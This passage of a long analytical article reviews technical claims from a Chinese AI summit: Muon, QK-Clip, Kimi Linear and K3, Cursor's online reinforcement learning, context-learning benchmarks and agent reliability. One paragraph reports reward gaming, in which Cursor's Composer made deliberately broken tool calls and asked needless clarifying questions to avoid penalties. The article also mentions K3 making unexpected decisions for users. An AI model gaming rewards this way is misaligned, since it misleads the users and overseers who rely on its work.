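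| MATH (competition mathematics) | 16.1 | 19.8 |

Yang said that basically all tasks improved, and most did. Programming improved most, general knowledge scores hardly changed, and the BBH score fell. Muon also showed little benefit when developers introduced it late in training. Liu and colleagues used it to fine-tune a finished Qwen model from Alibaba, which then scored 85.8 on GSM8K, compared with 89.8 when they used Adam.

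Later work supports Muon's advantage on bigger models, though not the exact factor of two. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) tested it on models with 30 billion and 72 billion parameters, and it matched or beat AdamW on both. Muon did even better when each step covered more text, while AdamW did not. Larger steps let a developer spread the work over more processors. Muon's extra calculation takes little time. Liu and colleagues put the optimizer's time at 1 to 3 percent of that spent on the main computation. *Dion* (2025) cites a theoretical overhead of only 0.5 percent for a 405-billion-parameter model, but points out that Moonshot's software made processors repeat some of the work.

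### QK-Clip and the training of Kimi K2

Muon made some attention scores grow very large when Moonshot tried it on larger models. In attention, the model computes a query vector q for the current token, which represents what information is relevant to it, and a key vector k for each token it could draw on. The score for a pair is q·k/√d, where d is the length of the vectors. An exponential function then turns the scores into weights that add up to one. With two tokens, a score difference of 1 gives weights of 73 and 27 percent, while a difference of 10 gives the higher-scoring token more than 99.99 percent. When scores become very large, part of the model can put nearly all the weight on a single token and get almost no information from the others, and the numbers may exceed what the hardware can represent accurately.

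According to *Kimi K2* (2025), the model's technical report, the largest attention scores soon passed 1,000 in a test model with 53 billion parameters. This happened more often with Muon than with AdamW. One existing remedy limits the scores, but the queries and keys used to compute them can keep growing. Another rescales every query and key, which didn't suit K2 because its compressed form of attention, multi-head latent attention (MLA), never produces the full keys when the model is in use.

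Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, acts on the weights that produce the queries and keys. After each training step, software checks the largest score S_max in each attention head (a unit that does its own looking back) against a threshold τ:

γ = min(1, τ / S_max)

W_q ← √γ · W_q  and  W_k ← √γ · W_k

Moonshot set the threshold τ to 100. If a head's largest score is 400, γ is 0.25 and √γ is 0.5. Halving both sets of weights reduces that score to 100, and a score of 40 in the same head falls to 10. Heads below the threshold stay unchanged. In practice only a few heads exceeded it, so adjusting each head separately disturbed training less. In MLA, all heads share one part of the key. Moonshot left that part unchanged and multiplied the matching part of the query by γ rather than √γ.

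Moonshot then trained Kimi K2 on 15.5 trillion tokens with no loss spikes, which are sudden jumps in the loss that can force engineers to go back to an earlier copy of the model. The largest scores rose quickly to 100 and stayed there until about 30 percent of the way through training, then started to fall on their own. Yang showed the smooth loss curve and called it "the most beautiful thing in the world". The curve is good evidence that the method was stable at this scale, but it doesn't show how much data Muon saved, because Moonshot didn't train a second K2 with AdamW. By the rule of thumb used above for Zhipu's models, training K2 took about 3 × 10^24 operations, more than 8,000 times as many as the largest model in the experiments behind the twofold claim.

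K2 has 1.04 trillion parameters but uses 32.6 billion for each token. It is a mixture-of-experts model, in which a layer contains many small networks ("experts") and a router chooses a few for each token. K2 has 384 experts per layer and uses eight, along with one that is always on. In smaller tests, Moonshot found that models with this 48-to-1 ratio of total to chosen experts reached the same loss with 1.69 times less computation than models with an 8-to-1 ratio.

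The engineers kept 64 attention heads, accepting a slightly higher loss to reduce the computation needed for long texts. Doubling the number to 128 would have lowered the loss by 0.5 to 1.2 percent, but it would have increased the computation needed to run the model by 83 percent at a length of 128,000 tokens.

Moonshot also got more training data from its good text by having a language model rewrite it. In one test, engineers trained an early version of K2 on encyclopedia text and asked it short factual questions. It answered 23.8 percent correctly when trained ten times on the original text and 28.9 percent when trained once on each of ten different rewritings. The limit on data that Yang described in his talk therefore looks less strict. But rewriting adds no new facts, and Moonshot rewrote each of its large knowledge collections at most twice. Its engineers also called factual accuracy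 and scaling to large datasets open challenges for synthetic data in general.

### Kimi Linear

The other half of Yang's plan was long context, which requires a lot of computation and memory because a Transformer compares each token with all the earlier ones. Reading n tokens takes about n²/2 comparisons, which is 500,000 for a thousand tokens and 500 billion for a million. The model also stores a record of each token in its key-value (KV) cache. *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models* (2026) gives the size of that record in Kimi models with MLA as 576 numbers per token in each layer. At two bytes per number, a million tokens take up about 1.15 gigabytes per layer, and the model rereads all of it for every token it writes.

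Linear attention replaces this growing record with a table of fixed size, so the cost of each new token stays the same however long the text is. This is close to the LSTM's fixed memory, whose weakness Yang had just described, and he acknowledged that earlier versions did worse than full attention on long texts. Moonshot's version, Kimi Delta Attention (KDA), depends on a better way of updating the table S:

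S_t = (I − β_t k_t k_tᵀ) Diag(α_t) S_{t−1} + β_t k_t v_tᵀ

Here k_t is the new token's key, scaled to length 1; v_t is the value to store under that key; and I is the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. β_t and the entries of α_t lie between 0 and 1. The model first fades the old table by multiplying each row by its own number from α_t. It looks up what the faded table holds under the new key, then moves that entry a fraction β_t of the way towards v_t. This correction is the "delta rule". To read from the table, the model calculates S_tᵀq_t, where q_t is the query.

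Suppose the table holds 4 under some key and the new value is 9. With no fading and β at 1, the entry becomes 9. With β at 0.5, it becomes 6.5. The oldest kind of linear attention would add the new value to the old one, giving 13.

Yang emphasized α most, which controls forgetting. An α of 0.99 keeps about 37 percent of an entry after 100 tokens, while 0.9 keeps almost nothing. Frankenstein Transformer's *KDA Attention*, the documentation for an open-source version, explains that the earlier Gated DeltaNet had one α for a whole head. KDA has a separate α for each row, so a head can keep some kinds of information for a long time and forget others quickly.

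Even so, a table of fixed size can hold only a limited number of facts before they interfere with each other. In Kimi Linear, Moonshot therefore put one full-attention layer after every three KDA layers. The full-attention layers can still find an exact detail far back in the text. Only about a quarter of the layers keep a record that grows with the text, so the KV cache shrinks by up to 75 percent.

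Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Kimi Linear*, report on a model of this kind with 48 billion parameters, 3 billion of them active. They compared it with a version that used MLA in every layer and had the same training recipe, and with another that mixed MLA with Gated DeltaNet. On MMLU-Pro, a harder test of general knowledge with short inputs, the KDA model scored 51.0, the Gated DeltaNet mixture 47.9 and the MLA-only version 47.2. Most of the gain on this test therefore came from KDA, not from mixing alone.

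ChinaTalk credits the design with a "6–10×" speedup in its summary, but in the longer transcript Yang says that it "may" be 6 to 10 times faster with a context of a million tokens. The published measurements support only the lower end of that range. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi Linear* repository, the design is about as fast as full attention at 4,000 tokens, so a user with an ordinary chat would notice no difference. It is 3.98 times as fast at 128,000 tokens and 6.3 times as fast at a million, though the last figure is for writing new tokens, not for reading the prompt.

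The summary also says that Kimi Linear outperforms full attention "for the first time on long-horizon tasks". Zhang and colleagues make a broader claim, reporting better results on short texts and in reinforcement learning as well as on long texts. But Kimi Linear still uses full attention in a quarter of its layers. The comparison, made at only one fairly small size, shows that a mixture can beat full attention, but not that linear attention can replace it completely.

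### From Kimi K2 to Kimi K3.1 Pro

Yang told the summit that Moonshot would build on Kimi Linear for its next model, K3, and that he hoped to continue to K100 over the next ten to twenty years despite the technology's risks. The company first improved K2. SiliconANGLE's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi-K2.6 model with 1T parameters, attention optimizations* (2026) reports that the April update still had a trillion parameters. According to Miraflow (2026), Moonshot reported that K2.6 scored 54.0 percent on Humanity's Last Exam with tools. In January, Yang had given the K2 family's score as 45 percent.

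K3 followed in July. In *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, Raschka describes it as essentially a scaled-up Kimi Linear. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly 60 times as many as Kimi Linear, and a context of a million tokens. Of its 93 layers, 69 use KDA and 24 use full attention. Yang was therefore right about his own next model, and Moonshot went from the Kimi Linear experiment to a flagship model in about nine months.

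The full-attention layers still use MLA, with an added gate that controls how much of their output passes on. K3 uses 16 of 896 experts for each token, a smaller share than K2. Moonshot also added Attention Residuals, which let a layer draw selectively on earlier layers instead of adding them all up equally. Raschka says they add about 4 percent to training and 2 percent to computation when the model is in use.

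Moonshot AI kept Muon for K3 in a new form. Its launch announcement, *Kimi K3* (2026), describes "Per-Head Muon", which treats each attention head as a separate matrix. The announcement doesn't mention QK-Clip. Treating the heads separately might have made runaway scores less common, but Moonshot doesn't say so, and K3 may still use QK-Clip.

Moonshot says these changes together made K3 about 2.5 times as efficient as K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains the figure as improvement for a given amount of computation. If that is right, K3's design could reach K2's level with about 40 percent of the computation. The figure combines the effects of the architecture, the sparser experts, the data and the training recipe, so outsiders can't tell how much came from the methods Yang presented. It also measures how efficiently K3 uses computation, while Yang's argument was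 about a shortage of tokens.

K3's results on long tasks are a better test of his second aim. On BrowseComp, which asks for obscure facts on the web, K3 scored 91.2 percent when software condensed its context after 300,000 tokens. It scored 90.4 percent with the full million-token window and no condensing. GLM-5 did well on this kind of test only when its old search results were deleted, whereas K3 lost less than a point by keeping everything. Some of the tasks may have used far less than the full window, so the result doesn't show how well K3 remembers a detail from 900,000 tokens earlier.

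CodePointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier* lists other scores from Moonshot's tests, including 88.3 percent on Terminal-Bench 2.1, where agents work through a command line, and 42.0 percent on SWE-Marathon, a set of long programming tasks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, scored K3 at 57.1 on its general index. K3 ranked fourth overall and first among open-weight models, the next of which scored 51.1.

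Moonshot changed the design again for K3.1 Pro, released in November. Raschka found that it keeps all 69 KDA layers but replaces full attention in the other 24 with DeepSeek's sparse attention, the method Zhipu had used in GLM-5. A small component selects up to 2,048 earlier tokens for the layer to look at, or about 0.2 percent of a million-token context. The model keeps the rest and can select them later, so it loses less information than it would with a fixed-size table alone.

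At the summit, Yang said that leading models had not yet adopted linear attention. By November, the main Chinese developers had. Alibaba's Qwen 3.5 and 3.8 use Gated DeltaNet layers, according to *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, and Raschka reports that Zhipu used KDA itself in GLM-5.3-Flash. These competitors' decisions are more convincing than Moonshot's own benchmarks, because they pay for the computing and so have a reason to choose carefully.

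### "Taste"

Near the end of his talk, Yang said that building a model meant creating a worldview, with decisions about what a good AI should do and what it should value. He thought that tokens from different models were not interchangeable, unlike units of electricity from Shenzhen and Beijing or pennies in a bank account. He expected models to become more varied in taste.

This is already partly true as a description. Developers shape a model's style through their training choices, and the K2 report describes one method. For tasks with no automatic check, such as creative writing, K2 wrote several answers and compared them in pairs against written criteria. Some criteria expressed the values Moonshot wanted in its assistant, some were meant to prevent tricks that would raise the score, and staff wrote others for particular kinds of request. Training then favored the answers K2 had ranked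 higher. Moonshot kept updating K2's judgement with results from tasks that a computer could check, but success at mathematics doesn't reliably indicate good prose. Two companies that trained the same base model with different criteria would get models that write differently.

The claim is weaker for work with a clear result. If two models both fix a bug and all the tests pass, a customer may not care which one wrote the code and may simply choose the cheaper one. Yang also had a commercial reason to believe in taste, because a company whose product is interchangeable with others can compete only on price.

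Popularity is the easiest evidence to find. GenAI Assembling's *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* says that K3 reached first place on WebDev Arena within hours of its launch. On that site, people compare web pages built by two models without knowing which model made which. Their votes reflect taste more than a programming test does, since a person can prefer one working page because it looks better. But a high rank shows that K3 pleased the average voter, while Yang claimed that models are good in different ways. His claim would have stronger support if designers kept choosing one model and executives another in blind tests, even when both models did the task correctly. If everyone came to prefer the same model, the differences between models would look more like ordinary differences in quality.

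The K3 announcement contains a more literal example of tokens that are not interchangeable. Moonshot warns that output can become "highly unstable" if a user switches to K3 in the middle of another model's session. It attributes this to training, in which K3 could always refer to its own earlier reasoning. A model can depend on a familiar format without having any taste, so this is little evidence for or against Yang's idea. Moonshot also gives a more relevant warning, that K3 sometimes makes unexpected decisions for the user when a request is unclear, because its training emphasized long and difficult tasks. Some people will want an agent that takes the initiative and others will find it irritating, but they can't tell from a benchmark score whether a model behaves this way.

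Taste would also be worth less to a company if competitors could copy it by training on the answers of the company's model. Miraflow reports that Anthropic accused Moonshot of doing this in February 2026, saying Moonshot had used thousands of fraudulent accounts to collect millions of conversations with Claude.

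## Yao Shunyu: models that go on learning after release

Yao Shunyu said people in every café in Silicon Valley were talking about autonomous learning, but they all meant something different by it. He thought autonomous learning was a matter of data and tasks rather than a single method, and that it was already happening, as "a gradual change rather than a sudden leap". Tang Jie, by contrast, expected a new paradigm to emerge within the year.

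Yao's examples of autonomous learning included a chatbot that adapts to its user, a coding agent that learns a company's software, and a system that becomes an expert in organic chemistry, as a doctoral student does. These differ in where the experience comes from and what counts as success. If a software test takes a minute and a chemistry experiment takes a week, a coding agent can get about 10,000 results in the time the chemistry system gets one. A training method that needs thousands of attempts may therefore be useless for chemistry even if it suits code.

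Whether autonomous learning was already happening depends on whether the learner is the whole AI system or only the model. In ChinaTalk's version, Yao says that an AI system consists of a model and a codebase, the software that determines how people use the model. He counts an improvement in either as the system learning. Continual learning is narrower, because the model itself has to learn.

### What learns in Yao's examples

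Yao said that ChatGPT kept using data from its users to get a better sense of how people talk. He didn't distinguish between two ways this could happen. Developers can train the next version on users' conversations, which changes the weights (the model's parameters) for everyone. The released model then learns nothing, and its developers replace it with a better one. Alternatively, the product can save a note that a user likes short answers and add it to the context of later conversations. The model then behaves differently for that user, but its weights stay the same.

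Cursor, the coding tool, is his strongest example, because its weights do change in response to use. The company did this first with Tab, a model that suggests a programmer's next edit, and Yao was probably referring to it when he spoke of retraining every few hours. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of the reward: 0.75 if the user accepts a suggestion, −0.25 if the user rejects it and 0 if the model suggests nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the average reward for making a suggestion is

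0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

A suggestion with a 40 percent chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, while one with a 10 percent chance loses 0.15. The model therefore learns to make no suggestion when the chance is below 25 percent. The training method needs examples of what the current model does, so Cursor has to release each new version before it can collect data for the next. One round took an hour and a half to two hours.

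The new Tab model made 21 percent fewer suggestions than the old one, and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. The number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), and the model had mostly learned when not to make a suggestion.

Cursor later applied the method to Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle of about five hours. Software turns billions of tokens of user interactions into rewards, training adjusts all the weights, and the company checks that the new version hasn't lost abilities before releasing it. In a comparison on real users, the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code rose by 2.28 percent and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13 percent. The gains are modest, and people still design the rewards and run the tests. All users share the same weights,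 so Composer learns what programmers in general want rather than how one company's software works. Cursor was still exploring versions for particular organizations.

Yao thought Cursor's work had attracted little attention because the company couldn't do its own pretraining and its models were weaker than OpenAI's. Cursor has since got around much of this problem by starting from someone else's model. PodRocket's *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* (2026) describes Composer as an open-source base model that Cursor trained further. By mid-2026, according to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, Composer 2.5 was close to the leading models on a test of coding agents. It cost $0.44 per task in its fast mode, compared with $4.14 for Claude Code with Opus 4.7 at its highest setting. Outsiders can't tell how much of that improvement came from live user feedback rather than ordinary training.

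Yao also said that Claude had written 95 percent of the code for "the Claude project". He almost certainly meant Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which he named a few sentences later. Mike Krieger, then Anthropic's product chief, had guessed on a podcast in mid-2025 that the share was 95 percent or more. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, said in a post reproduced by Willison (2025) that the tool had written every line of his 259 code contributions in the previous thirty days. In late January, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Cherny had written no code himself for more than two months. Yao's figure was therefore reasonable for this one product.

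It did not apply to the whole company. Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed a claim in late 2025 that the company had reached 90 percent. According to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the company's merged code in May 2026, up from low single digits before Claude Code's release in February 2025.

Writing this code does not change Claude's weights. It improves the surrounding software, which helps Anthropic's developers get more done, and they may then train a better model. A compiler, which turns source code into something a computer can run, can also process its own source code, but nobody would say that it learns by doing so. According to ITPro's *Anthropic Labs chief Mike Krieger claims Claude is essentially writing itself*, Krieger said in February that "Claude is now writing Claude". His description is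 accurate for the product but misleading for the model.

### Why continual learning is hard

The oldest problem is that new training overwrites old abilities. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting, and it happens because the same weights serve many purposes. Suppose a toy model has two weights, *a* and *b*, both equal to 1. It answers an old question with *a* + *b*, which should be 2, and a new question with *a* alone, which should be 3. Training on the new question raises *a* to 3, but the answer to the old question then becomes 4. The model would answer both correctly if *a* were 3 and *b* were −1, but training reaches those values only if the old question is still in the data.

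A language model has billions of weights and was trained on far too many examples to repeat them all whenever a user teaches it something. To limit forgetting, developers can mix in a sample of the old data, restrict how far the weights move, or use earlier versions of the model as teachers, which Zhipu did at the end of GLM-5's training. Each method adds work and protects only the abilities that developers think to preserve or test.

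Feedback from users is also harder to learn from than the results of a program's tests. People sometimes accept bad code because they are in a hurry, or delete good code because they have changed their minds. Suppose 80 percent of an agent's edits survive and a new version raises that by 2.28 percent, to about 81.8 percent. A company would need more than 7,000 edits from each version to detect the difference reliably. Cursor has enough users to collect that much data, but a model that learns from one person would not get enough.

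A model can also learn to exploit the way a company measures satisfaction. Cursor at first discarded examples with incorrect tool calls, so Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail and avoid a penalty. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, since it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. Cursor's engineers noticed both problems and changed the reward. Jackson and colleagues argue that cheating is easier to spot with real users than in simulated tasks, because users complain when they don't get what they need. This is plausible for broken code, but less so for a chatbot that learns to flatter people.

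Improving models without users is not easy either. 每日经济新闻's *AI春晚”智源大会主角更替继续，AI狂潮寻找下一站* (2026), a report from a large Beijing AI conference in June, describes AI "self-evolution" as one of the most discussed topics there. An Bo of Nanyang Technological University said he believed in the idea, but that a weak system could hardly improve itself in a closed environment and still needed feedback from real use.

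A model's context is temporary, so software that doesn't change the weights has to save notes and select which ones to put back into the context. In Geopolitechs' version, Yang Qiang, the federated learning researcher on the panel, said that too much memory had introduced noise in some of his early experiments and interfered with reasoning. He suggested that models might need something like sleep, which he said helps the human brain clear out noise.

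### Tang's and Lin's views of memory

Tang listed memory among the abilities in which people were still far ahead of models. He said that a person has short-term, working and long-term memory, and added a fourth level, the knowledge that humanity records and shares. He wanted large models to have all four. He did not consider even a person's long-term memory to be knowledge, because it disappears unless somebody writes it down. If his own knowledge never reached somewhere like Wikipedia, he said, it might be gone in a hundred years and would only be noise to a future model.

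Today's models have rough equivalents of the individual levels. The context works like short-term and working memory, while saved notes and the weights both hold information for longer. Pretraining draws on the fourth level, since it uses what people have published. But models have no dependable way to move a lesson from one level to the next. If an agent discovers during a task that a company's test server fails every Monday, a saved note is enough for that company, and the fact would be useless in weights that everyone shares. But a better way of diagnosing faulty servers would be worth teaching to every copy of the model. Cursor's training loop does part of this sorting, because a pattern across thousands of programmers changes the shared model, while one programmer's reaction has little effect.

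Lin Junyang thought existing memory products did little more than recall past events. He wondered whether memory might reach a critical point at which the system suddenly felt like a person, and compared it to the moment a film begins to feel real. He thought that point was at least a year away. He expected the technology to improve steadily, so the breakthrough would be in how people experienced it.

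He thought deeper understanding required a long context. Qwen could already handle over a million tokens, and his team had reached several million internally, but he said even this might not be enough. His estimate extends to January 2027 at the earliest, so it could still prove correct. It is also difficult to check, because people will disagree about when software feels human.

### Tencent's tests of learning from context

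In February, Yao's team at Tencent and researchers at Fudan University published a test of whether models can learn something new from a text and use it straight away. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) lists Yao as the last author. The "CL" stands for context learning, not continual learning. Experts wrote the benchmark's 500 contexts and 1,899 tasks around material that a model is unlikely to have seen in training. They invented legal systems and programming languages, altered historical events and scientific definitions, and used obscure or very recent documents. Without the contexts, the model that the researchers tested solved fewer than 1 percent of the tasks, so the material was new to it.

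The best of ten models, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7 percent of the tasks, and the average was 17.2 percent. Among models from companies at the summit, Kimi K2 Thinking solved 17.6 percent, Tencent's own HY 2.0 solved 17.2 percent and Qwen 3 Max Thinking solved 14.1 percent. These low scores partly reflect strict marking. Tasks have an average of 16.6 yes-or-no criteria each, and a model has to meet all of them to solve a task. A model that met each criterion 92 percent of the time, independently of the others, would solve only about a quarter of the tasks. GPT-5.1 also did the marking. In a check of 100 solutions, people agreed with over 90 percent of its judgements. That is enough agreement to show that the tasks were hard, but differences of a point or two between models remain uncertain.

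Strict marking catches mistakes like one made by Gemini 3 Pro, which was given a manual for a fictional drone delivery service. The user asked for an urgent delivery of hazardous material, using a command that would skip the safety checks. The model correctly refused to use the command, which was not in the manual, but the alternative it wrote left out the required airspace request and did not specify the drone or destination.

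More reasoning helped only a little, raising GPT-5.1's score from 21.2 to 23.7 percent. Scores fell as inputs got longer, by more than 20 points for Claude Opus 4.5 between the shortest and the longest. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (July 2026) tested twelve existing methods on the same benchmark and found limited gains over simply giving the model the whole context. It traced 95.5 percent of the requirements it examined to the task or its context, mostly to explicit statements, so the models had the information they needed but failed to use it.

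Dou and colleagues present context learning as an alternative to continual learning because it lets a model specialize immediately, without forgetting or expensive training. Their argument is strong for a job that fits into one session, such as applying an unfamiliar manual, but weaker for an employee-like agent that should be better in its sixth month than in its first. About half the tasks in CL-bench depend on earlier ones, but the experts designed them around the standard solutions to those earlier tasks. The benchmark therefore measures how well a model learns from a text rather than whether it builds on its own experience.

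The team's next test, *CL-bench Life* (2026), came closer to testing the personal memory Lin had talked about. Its 405 contexts include group chats, private notes and exercise logs. In one example, a model has to work out from a long, messy group chat when and where a book club will have dinner, who can come and who settled the plans. The best model, GPT-5.4, solved 19.3 percent of the tasks, and the average was 13.8 percent. Models often confused the people in group chats. Scores depended little on the length of the material this time, so a longer context window alone would not have fixed the problem. The results support Lin's caution, at least for the models available in April.

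Yao returned to the subject on 5 June in a public conversation with Dowson Tong, a senior executive vice president of Tencent. In 半月谈's *万字长文讲清AI最新趋势及如何真正落地* (2026), a transcript, he compares pretraining and post-training to a hammer that can hit any nail, and says that finding good problems has become harder than finding methods. This resembles his January claim that autonomous learning was a matter of tasks. He also told Tong that context was becoming more important, and connected this with what he had said at AGI-Next.

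As a practical example of learning from use, Yao said Tencent had released a preview of its new model partly to find faults that benchmarks had missed. Benchmark questions tend to be long and precise, he said, while real users often write a vague sentence or two and then keep asking follow-up questions. Feedback from Yuanbao, Tencent's chatbot, had also helped inspire the work on context learning. Here the developers did the learning, since they saw what went wrong, built a better test and could then train the next model to do well on it. According to TMTPost's summary of the conversation, Yao called the algorithms for large models fairly trivial and stressed infrastructure, data and evaluation. Even so, he told Tong that China did too little exploratory research and that he wanted more of it at Tencent.

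### What would convince anyone?

Yao thought the biggest obstacle was a lack of imagination. People could easily picture success in reasoning, such as a model's mathematics score jumping from 10 to 80. But if a company announced in 2026 or 2027 that its system had achieved self-learning, he asked, what would the system have to do to convince others? He suggested making a lot of money by trading, or solving scientific problems that people had been unable to solve.

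Trading profits would be weak evidence that a system goes on learning by itself. Suppose a system earns 10 percent a year on average, and its yearly results vary with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. It would take four years for the average to be two standard errors above zero, a common threshold for ruling out luck. If a thousand systems with an expected return of zero traded over the same period, about 23 would pass that threshold by chance. A genuinely profitable system might also follow a fixed rule, or have staff who retrain it every night, and its owner would have good reasons not to reveal how it works.

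Solving an open scientific problem is stronger evidence of ability. In mathematics, a computer can check every step of a proof written in a suitable formal language, so luck is much easier to rule out than in trading.

But a proof demonstrates a system's ability without showing how the system acquired it. The developer may have trained a stronger model beforehand by known methods and kept its weights fixed throughout the work. A mathematician may also have guided the approach.

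A million-line proof at ten tokens a line would take 10 million tokens. That is ten times what a million-token context can hold, so the system would have to keep much of the work outside it. Once a computer has checked an intermediate result, later steps can rely on it without proving it again. Knowledge can build up this way without the model changing. This might be self-learning under Yao's broad definition, which includes the surrounding software, but it isn't evidence of continual learning.

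A before-and-after comparison would be more convincing than any single achievement. A company could let a system work in one field for several months, then test it against a copy of the original on new problems from that field, giving both the same tools and computing power. If the experienced system did better, it would have learned something. Retesting it without its saved notes would show whether the improvement was in the notes or the weights, and testing it on unrelated tasks would show what it had forgotten. Engineers also couldn't help the system during those months, which is the hardest condition to meet, since even Cursor's fast training loop needed people to repair its rewards.

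### AI that helps to build AI

Li Guangmi asked where self-learning would first break through. In Geopolitechs' version, Lin answered that automated AI researchers might not need much self-learning, because training models could become a standardized job. If he is right, AI could speed up its own development even if each model stays fixed after release.

Anthropic has published the most evidence that this is happening. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes an internal experiment that compared Claude's choice of the next research step with a human researcher's at difficult points in real projects. Claude's score rose from 51 percent in November 2025 to 64 percent in April 2026. It is unclear what the score measures, because the article says the experiment tested for a better choice but also that the score shows how often Claude matched the human's judgement.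 Luo Fuli, who leads Xiaomi's MiMo models, said at the June conference in Beijing that the remaining gap between models and top researchers was mainly in asking valuable questions.

In September, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimated that Claude, under human supervision, had led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. That looks more sudden than the gradual change Yao described. But the increase may overstate how much Claude's ability changed, because a task counts only once Claude goes from helping to leading, and many tasks could reach that point at about the same time. The estimate also relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models.

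When AI leads more of the research, the work does not speed up by the same amount, because a researcher can get code much faster and still wait just as long for a training run to finish. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) reports that in August Anthropic thought AI had made its research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast as without AI.

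METR, an outside evaluator, reached a similar result in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on internal data. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. Globaia gives METR's range as 1.3 to 3 times and reports its best guess that AI caused about 80 percent of the speedup. On those central figures, AI alone would have made progress about 1.7 or 1.8 times as fast, which is consistent with Anthropic's statement that it had not reached a doubling. METR also found that AI was mostly assisting researchers and could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training on its own. Readers cannot check much of this, because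 Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

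## Lin Junyang: agents that work for days and start tasks themselves

The most easily tested forecast about agents came from the moderator, Li Guangmi. He told the panel that agents could already work in the background for three to five hours and do what would take a person one to two days. He said people in the field expected this to grow to one or two weeks of human work in 2026. Zhong, who covered the summit for The Standard, attributes the forecast of multi-week tasks to "industry leaders", but in the panel transcripts Li gives the figure. Yao Shunyu, who answered first, gave no number and said only that models for businesses kept improving. Lin Junyang was "willing to believe" that the next generation of agents could handle tasks that long.

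### Delegated agents

Lin described a delegated agent, which gets a vague goal and then works for a long time without anyone stepping in. In an ordinary chat, by contrast, a person gives an instruction, reads the result and corrects it. An agent asked to make a company's website faster, for example, would have to measure the pages, find out what slows them down, choose a fix, check that nothing else has broken and give up on ideas that don't work. Lin thought such an agent would have to "evolve" during the job. It could do this through changes to its weights or by keeping notes on what it had tried.

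The transcripts differ on whether these agents already existed. In ChinaTalk's transcript, Lin says that "our agents have now become" more like delegated ones, while in the Geopolitechs transcript he describes what future agents should be. In both, he thinks they require a great deal from the model, which is one reason he thinks the model is the product.

Yang Qiang classified agents by who sets the goal and who makes the plan. He said people still did both, and that most agents were "just glorified prompt languages". He expected agents to develop in four stages, ending with systems that set their own goals and make their own plans, and thought models would reach the last stage by learning from records of how people work. Lin's delegated agent is at an intermediate stage, because a person sets the goal and the agent makes the plan.

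Lin also wanted to go a step further and let the environment prompt the model, which would then decide for itself what to do. A basic version needs no new kind of model. Ordinary software can watch for an event, such as a failed test or a new message, add a description of it to the context and run the model. It is harder to get the model to judge whether the event calls for action. Suppose a correct action saves *b* hours, a wrong one costs *c* hours, and the action is correct with probability *p*. Acting is worthwhile on average only if

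*p* > *c* / (*b* + *c*)

The threshold for Cursor's Tab model was only 25 percent, because a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. If restarting a server without being asked would save one hour when it is the right move and waste 99 hours when it isn't, the agent should be more than 99 percent sure before doing it. An agent that is right 95 percent of the time would be helpful for making suggestions, but not reliable enough to restart the server unasked.

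### How errors compound

Yang Qiang identified the main technical obstacle, which is that errors compound exponentially in a chain of agents. They also compound over the steps that a single agent takes. If every step must be right and each succeeds independently with probability *p*, the chance of completing *n* steps is *pⁿ*. An agent that is 99 percent reliable at each step completes 100 steps about 37 percent of the time, and one that is 99.9 percent reliable does so about 90 percent of the time. Over 1,000 steps, the second agent succeeds only about 37 percent of the time. To have the same chance of success on a task five times as long, an agent must make errors about one-fifth as often, so Li's forecast implied a large improvement in reliability within a year.

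Some of that improvement can come from checking. Suppose the agent checks each step and retries once if it finds a mistake. Assume also that the retry is as reliable as the first try and that the check never rejects correct work.

| Reliability of each step | Share of mistakes the check catches | Chance of completing 100 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | none | 37% |
| 99% | half | 60% |
| 99% | nine in ten | 90% |
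| 99.9% | none | 90% |

In the third row, the check misses an error in 0.1 percent of steps, and the second try fails in another 0.009 percent. A good check therefore reduces failures about as much as switching to a model that makes a tenth as many mistakes. Checking only at the end is less efficient. Three complete attempts by the 99 percent agent give about a 75 percent chance of at least one success, but they can take 300 steps.

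In practice, attempts aren't independent. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that on tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third and failed every time on another third. Retrying could help only with the rest. Retrying also can't undo an email an agent has already sent.

Yang Qiang doubted that developers could ever remove errors completely. He cited Gödel's incompleteness theorem and said that large models can't prove their own correctness. Gödel showed that a consistent formal system capable of ordinary arithmetic can't prove its own consistency. But a separate program can check whether a particular piece of work is correct, so the theorem has little bearing on how reliable an agent with good tests can become.

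### Did agents reach a week of human work?

METR measures the length of tasks that an agent can complete. For most tasks in its original set, it paid skilled programmers, machine-learning engineers and security specialists to do the work, and took an average of the times of those who succeeded. It then gave the tasks to AI agents and fitted a curve to the results, which can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^β)

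Here *t* is the time a person needs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance of success is one half, so *h* is the 50 percent time horizon.

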